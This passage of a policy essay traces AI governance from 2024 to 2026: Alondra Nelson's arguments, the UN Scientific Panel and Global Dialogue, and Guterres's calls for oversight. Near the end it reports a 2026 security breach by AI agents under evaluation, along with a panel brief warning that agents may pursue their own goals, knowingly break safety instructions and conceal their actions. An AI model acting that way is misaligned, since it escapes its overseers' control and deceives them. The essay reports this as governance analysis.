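The second claim is the most important for policy and the hardest to defend as she stated it. Catalytic converters show that a rule can create demand for an invention, but carmakers had to develop and fit the devices, and drivers paid for them. Aviation rules make flying safe enough to attract passengers, but they also make new aircraft slower and more expensive to bring to market. Both examples refute the view that regulation always holds back innovation. To show that it never does, she would have needed to consider rules that failed, or products that companies abandoned because of regulation.

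The alignment example is better, because the safety work itself improved the product. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research and helped make chatbots useful. But other safety measures, such as months of testing before a release, can delay a product without improving it.

Nelson made her fullest case two months later in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (Nelson, 2025), an essay for *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. She rejects the picture of innovation as a hare and policy as a tortoise, and argues that some companies create the gap between the two on purpose. Uber, for example, entered markets where the rules for its kind of service were undefined, and claimed that its technology put it outside existing taxi law. She thinks AI companies similarly exaggerate how new their products are.

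She proposes three responses for governments:

- They can apply existing laws, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2024 against companies that used AI to deceive people.
- They can write new ones, such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.
- They can revise their guidance in numbered versions, as software companies do, which the US standards institute NIST has begun to do with its framework for managing AI risks.

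These examples are good evidence that governments can act quickly. They are weaker evidence about the effect on innovation, which could not yet be measured for the most recent laws. The essay also concedes that effective governance requires "balancing innovation with the public good", which implies that the two can conflict. Later in 2025, in the conversation with Green, Nelson described policymaking as a matter of trade-offs and politics. Her position is more convincing as the weaker claim that safety and progress often support each other, and that good rules can make conflicts between them rarer and less severe.

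In the same conversation, she said that constraints force people to innovate, and that without basketball's three-point line there would be no Stephen Curry, the sport's great long-range shooter. But the line rewards long shots with an extra point and forbids nothing, so it is closer to a prize or a subsidy than to a safety rule. The analogy therefore supports incentives for socially useful AI more than it supports restrictions.

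Nelson said, almost in passing, that companies sometimes quietly admit they would like some guardrails, because common rules would free them from a race to the bottom. If every developer must run the same tests, none falls behind by running them. One country's rules don't protect its developers from foreign competitors who are exempt, so the same reasoning supports international rules. Nelson did not extend the argument to international rules, but the Advisory Body used a version of it in its final report.

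### Vance's case and the refusal to sign

Vance gave the opposing view on 11 February, the day after the dinner. He promised American dominance in AI and warned other countries, especially EU members, against "tightening the screws". He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

He treats AI as a contest that the fastest builder wins. Computing power and electricity are limited, so time and money that companies spend on foreign rules leave them with less for construction. Delay also hurts patients and workers who might benefit from a new tool but must wait for it. This is a serious objection to any claim that rules have no downside, but it is a weaker case against safety work in general, because testing a model and building a power station mostly need different people and resources. A country could also win the contest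 without its citizens sharing in the gains, which was Nelson's point about purpose.

The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's final statement, which 60 countries supported, including France, India and China. Both had signed the corresponding statements at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Nelson had told *Wired* five months earlier that countries felt they needed to work together, but after Paris it was harder to assume this of the American government.

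She discussed the outcome the following month with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (2025). She disputed the idea that the hosts had suddenly dropped safety, saying they had planned an "AI Action Summit" from the start, with a broader agenda than AI safety in the narrow sense. She took Vance to be telling other countries to choose between the United States and its rivals. But she expected almost a decade of multilateral work to survive him, and noted that the first Trump administration had taken the United States into the Global Partnership on AI.

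Nelson listed the OECD, the Global Partnership, the G7 and the G20, but not the UN. Her "path dependency" argument, that established arrangements are hard to undo, applies better to these older forums than to UN bodies that did not yet exist. If these forums were the only ones to survive, the gap in representation that the Advisory Body had criticised would remain.

At a Harvard event in October 2025, Nelson compared policy to a pendulum and said that attention to AI's harms was "in an ebb, but it will flow again", according to Meg Foley Yoder's report for the university's Kennedy School.

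### Her remarks in 2026

In January 2026 Nelson returned to the difference between governance and regulation in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, an article for *Science*. She warned that the Trump administration's approach was one of the most interventionist in a generation, despite its language of deregulation (Nelson, 2026). In an online discussion on 22 January, Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), she said the administration had weakened agencies that policed fraud, monopoly and discrimination in AI. She said it was also steering the industry by taking a stake in the chipmaker Intel, controlling exports, restricting visas, choosing which research to fund and trying to override state laws. She called this a "rearrangement" of regulation.

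Her main worry was accountability. When an American agency writes a formal rule, it normally has to publish a draft and invite comments, and opponents can challenge the rule in court. She argued that decisions such as buying a share of a company have no such safeguards. Nelson accepted that the administration had cut some rules, and it could reply that removing obligations from AI developers, as it did, is what most people mean by deregulation. Her wider definition is still useful for international policy because export controls help decide which countries can buy advanced chips. A government that opposes global AI governance may therefore already be governing AI in other countries.

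Nelson does not seem to have commented publicly on the next summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Its outcome was partly consistent with what she had told Hendrix about multilateral work continuing. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration while still opposing formal structures for global governance, and the agenda moved from safety towards adoption and development. That month Nelson was a guest on a podcast, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026). The host, who had been one of four people focused on safety among the 30 members of a Canadian government task force on AI strategy, wanted to ask her how to make AI safe when few people seemed interested in regulating it.

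On 22 October 2026, Nelson opened the Edge Dialogues, a series of events run by Tech Policy Press and the Privacy Center at Georgetown Law. *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026) is the transcript. Her subject was "futures" and who gets to build them, and she began with the manifestos of technology investors, which she had been studying for 18 months. In one, Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel co-founded, laments inventions that never arrived, such as a nuclear-powered car that Ford imagined in 1958, and blames a loss of nerve. Nelson had told Hendrix in 2025 that AI companies "imagined a future for us that many of us may not want". This concern comes before any choice of institution, because governments that accept the companies' picture of the future can negotiate only its details.

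Nelson's only known comment on the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue is in the published version of her Vietnam talk, where she cites both as signs that the Global Digital Compact had begun to put the Advisory Body's ideas into practice. She gave the talk seven months before the General Assembly established the panel. There is no known comment by her on how either body has worked since then, but she speaks in public often and may well have made one.

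## What governments did with the proposals, September 2024 to December 2026

Governments took up two of the seven recommendations almost at once. On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on governing it. Minkara, on the website of the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation. The Advisory Body probably deserves credit for the panel, but mostly for its interim report, in which its members had suggested something like the IPCC nine months earlier. Three days was hardly enough time for the final report to shape the Compact.

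### Negotiating resolution 79/325

The Compact left the details of both bodies open. Spain and Costa Rica led several months of negotiations in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

Delegates disagreed about how closely governments should be involved with the panel's scientists. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the developing countries' negotiating bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Independence from large technology companies was much less controversial.

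The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", and Denmark's delegate welcomed the consensus on behalf of the European Union. The United States did not ask for a vote on the resolution, though it demanded one that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Washington was apparently willing at that stage to let the AI bodies be created.

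### How the new bodies differ from the proposals

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a panel much like the one the Advisory Body had proposed. The Advisory Body had suggested 30 to 50 experts, and the UN Scientific Panel has 40, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write one report a year and may add thematic briefs. The resolution left out the proposed quarterly digests on the SDGs. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the likely effects of a policy but cannot tell governments to adopt it.

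Governments gained more say over the panel's membership than they had over the Advisory Body's, which Guterres chose himself. For the panel, he runs an open call and proposes 40 people, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the General Assembly appoints them. No country or employer may have more than two members. UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply, and members must do so throughout their term.

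Governments have little control over the panel once its members are appointed. Its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but neither governments nor the UN approve the findings. This is close to what the Advisory Body wanted, and it allows the panel to work quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the IPCC needs six or seven years for a full assessment, partly because its drafts go through extensive review, which helps its reports withstand scrutiny. The AI panel reports every year, so it has to manage with less review.

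The Global Dialogue is a reduced version of the policy dialogue the Advisory Body proposed. It meets once a year instead of twice, for no more than two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its seven topics include safety, human rights, compatible national rules and open-source software, but not the voluntary reporting of serious AI incidents, which was one of the four tasks the Advisory Body had given the forum. However, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which goes beyond exchanging good practice but is far from a treaty.

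Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from July, already included this restriction. The Advisory Body had not assigned weapons to any of its proposed institutions either. The resolution provides no new money. Existing UN staff support the panel and the Dialogue, and donors may contribute if the UN makes their contributions public.

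### The February 2026 vote and the American position

*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600. Staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's own technology office reviewed them. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people Guterres had recommended. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

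The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She cited national sovereignty and said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

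This objection misdescribes the two bodies. The panel reviews existing research and is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Human rights, one of the missions she wanted the UN to return to, is also one of the Dialogue's seven topics. The objection is more serious as a forecast, because "common understandings" could later become the basis for rules, and rules written by others would put the country that leads in AI at the greatest risk of losing ground.

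America's allies did not share the fear. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and several others joined. Ukraine also supported the panel, but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, who Ukraine said managed a leading state-owned bank. The British representative asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

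By the summer Washington was promoting an alternative. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global governance framework at the 25 June summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. He wanted governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 34 other countries that signed the summit's statement on AI, and lists Costa Rica and El Salvador among the new members of Pax Silica. Costa Rica had helped to lead the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and El Salvador's ambassador was about to co-chair the Global Dialogue, so these governments evidently saw no need to choose between the American and UN efforts.

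China supports the UN bodies and also has its own project, a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up. No Western countries and few African ones joined, according to experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened that month.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first full Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. On either count, most of the 118 countries that the Advisory Body had found were not party to any of the main initiatives outside the UN attended. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption,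 economic growth and liberty.

The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions in the preceding six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This is better evidence than the Advisory Body's own survey that who takes part affects which risks reach the agenda. It also means a government-led forum will tend to favour access to AI over control of it.

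The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI can help development if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks.
- Closing the divides in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and children's safety in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
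- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few delegations would object to any of these, and the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Even on human rights, delegations agreed less than it appears. The *EJIL: Talk!* article found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights law. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the bloc's omission does not mean that all its members object, only that the bloc could not, or did not want to, put the subject in a common text. According to the article, universal access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

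The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. De Mooij (2026), in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, points out that the co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors because they must produce the common understandings in time for a review of the Compact in September 2027. In that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The Dialogue has no meeting scheduled after New York, while the panel members' terms run until February 2029.

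### The other five recommendations

Resolution 79/325 established none of the other five institutions. The Compact contains partial substitutes for some of them. In it, governments asked Guterres for options for voluntary funding of AI capacity-building, called on standards organisations to work together, and requested a UN working group on data governance. Individual agencies may have done further work.

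Funding was still under discussion in 2026. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, made a statement in Geneva, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calling for financing and measurable progress. In November, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that governments, companies and philanthropies would pay for together. These pools resemble the shared computers the Advisory Body had wanted its fund to support.

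The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Gill, coordinates the panel's secretariat with staff from ITU and UNESCO. It does some of the work the members intended for the proposed AI office, but according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, the UN's AI efforts remain dispersed across numerous bodies.

| Recommendation | Position by December 2026 |
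|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Created in August 2025, working since February 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Created, but yearly instead of twice-yearly; future after May 2027 undecided |
| Standards exchange | Call for cooperation in the Compact; compatible rules are a Dialogue topic |
| Capacity development network | Capacity-building is a Dialogue topic, to draw on existing UN programmes |
| Global fund for AI | Request for voluntary financing options in the Compact |
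| Global AI data framework | Request for a working group on data governance in the Compact |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A broader technology office does part of the job |

Governments acted fastest on the cheapest proposals, a panel of unpaid experts and an annual two-day meeting. Neither requires a country to change its laws. Many developing countries wanted the fund and the capacity network more, but these depend on donors.

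### The UN Scientific Panel's first reports

The panel elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. It first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; individual wellbeing and child safety; and the management of AI systems. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Tanner and colleagues highlight some of the findings behind it. The amount of software work that AI agents could do was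 doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The panel also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to users' mental health. Among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent.

The panel also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI well but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. The co-chairs nevertheless made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. These positions are hard to reconcile. If waiting for clear evidence is dangerous, governments need advice on how to act without it, which the panel's mandate prevents it from giving.

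Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised a different problem in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They argued that the panel's value comes from its independence, but that the report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates that independence. The British representative had expressed much the same concern in February. Freedom from UN approval protects the panel from governments, but it does not show readers how members with ties to companies or states handle those interests.

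The next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a thematic brief released on 21 September, was more alarming. It covers loss of control, which the panel defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A security breach that summer by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating prompted the brief. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says that three conditions researchers had long warned about were present together in a real system: a goal that its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

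People stopped the incident, but the panel concluded that this does not guarantee control over more capable agents. Its immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had failed. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for states protecting one another from common threats.

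The Advisory Body had paid far less attention to this danger, which the experts in its 2024 survey had put near the bottom of their concerns. The survey covered only the period up to November 2025, so the experts were not necessarily wrong. But the incident came within a year of that date, and a focus on near-term risks gave governments little reason to prepare for it. The panel did respond quickly. According to Tanner and colleagues, it had been planning briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures, but published this one first.

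### Guterres's call and the conditions for stronger institutions

By September 2026 some leading AI researchers and executives were calling for a slowdown. Guterres told reporters on 16 September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A developer that stops cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped too. That month President Trump instead brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

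On 23 November, at the summit in Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, the task that governments had left out of the Dialogue's list. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

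The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also warned about AI in targeting and nuclear command, which neither the panel nor the Dialogue may address. His proposal on baselines and verification would involve the UN in monitoring and compliance, functions for which the Advisory Body had not recommended an institution.

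The members had named three developments that might justify going that far: uncontrollable AI, untraceable systems and signs of superintelligence. The argument that events now meet these conditions rests mainly on the first. The members required only the "prospect" of losing control, and the UN's scientists now say that people may not be able to control more capable agents reliably. Capabilities have also grown substantially since 2024, when the members saw no sign of superintelligence. If the doubling rate in the preliminary report held for the 27 months from September 2024 to December 2026, the capacity of AI agents for software work grew between 15-fold and 100-fold.

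A sceptic could answer that people contained the agents, that better security might have prevented the breach, and that investigators traced the agents to a known company. The panel itself declined to predict a severe loss of control. The political obstacles that discouraged the members from backing an agency also remain. States have still not accepted international obligations for such an agency to enforce, and the country with most of the computing power rejects global governance of AI.

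The incident probably meets the condition about control, as worded. It does not meet the condition about untraceable systems, and the members never said what would count as a sign of superintelligence. But one condition is enough to reopen the question, because the members presented the three as separate reasons for concern. The sceptic's best points are about whether states would agree to stronger institutions, not whether they need them.

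The timetable is also difficult. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The May 2027 Dialogue is the obvious place to prepare it, and the review of the Compact falls two months before Guterres's deadline of November 2027. If governments agree on a framework that November and emergency monitoring takes as long to set up as the members estimated, they could not expect a working system before the end of 2030.
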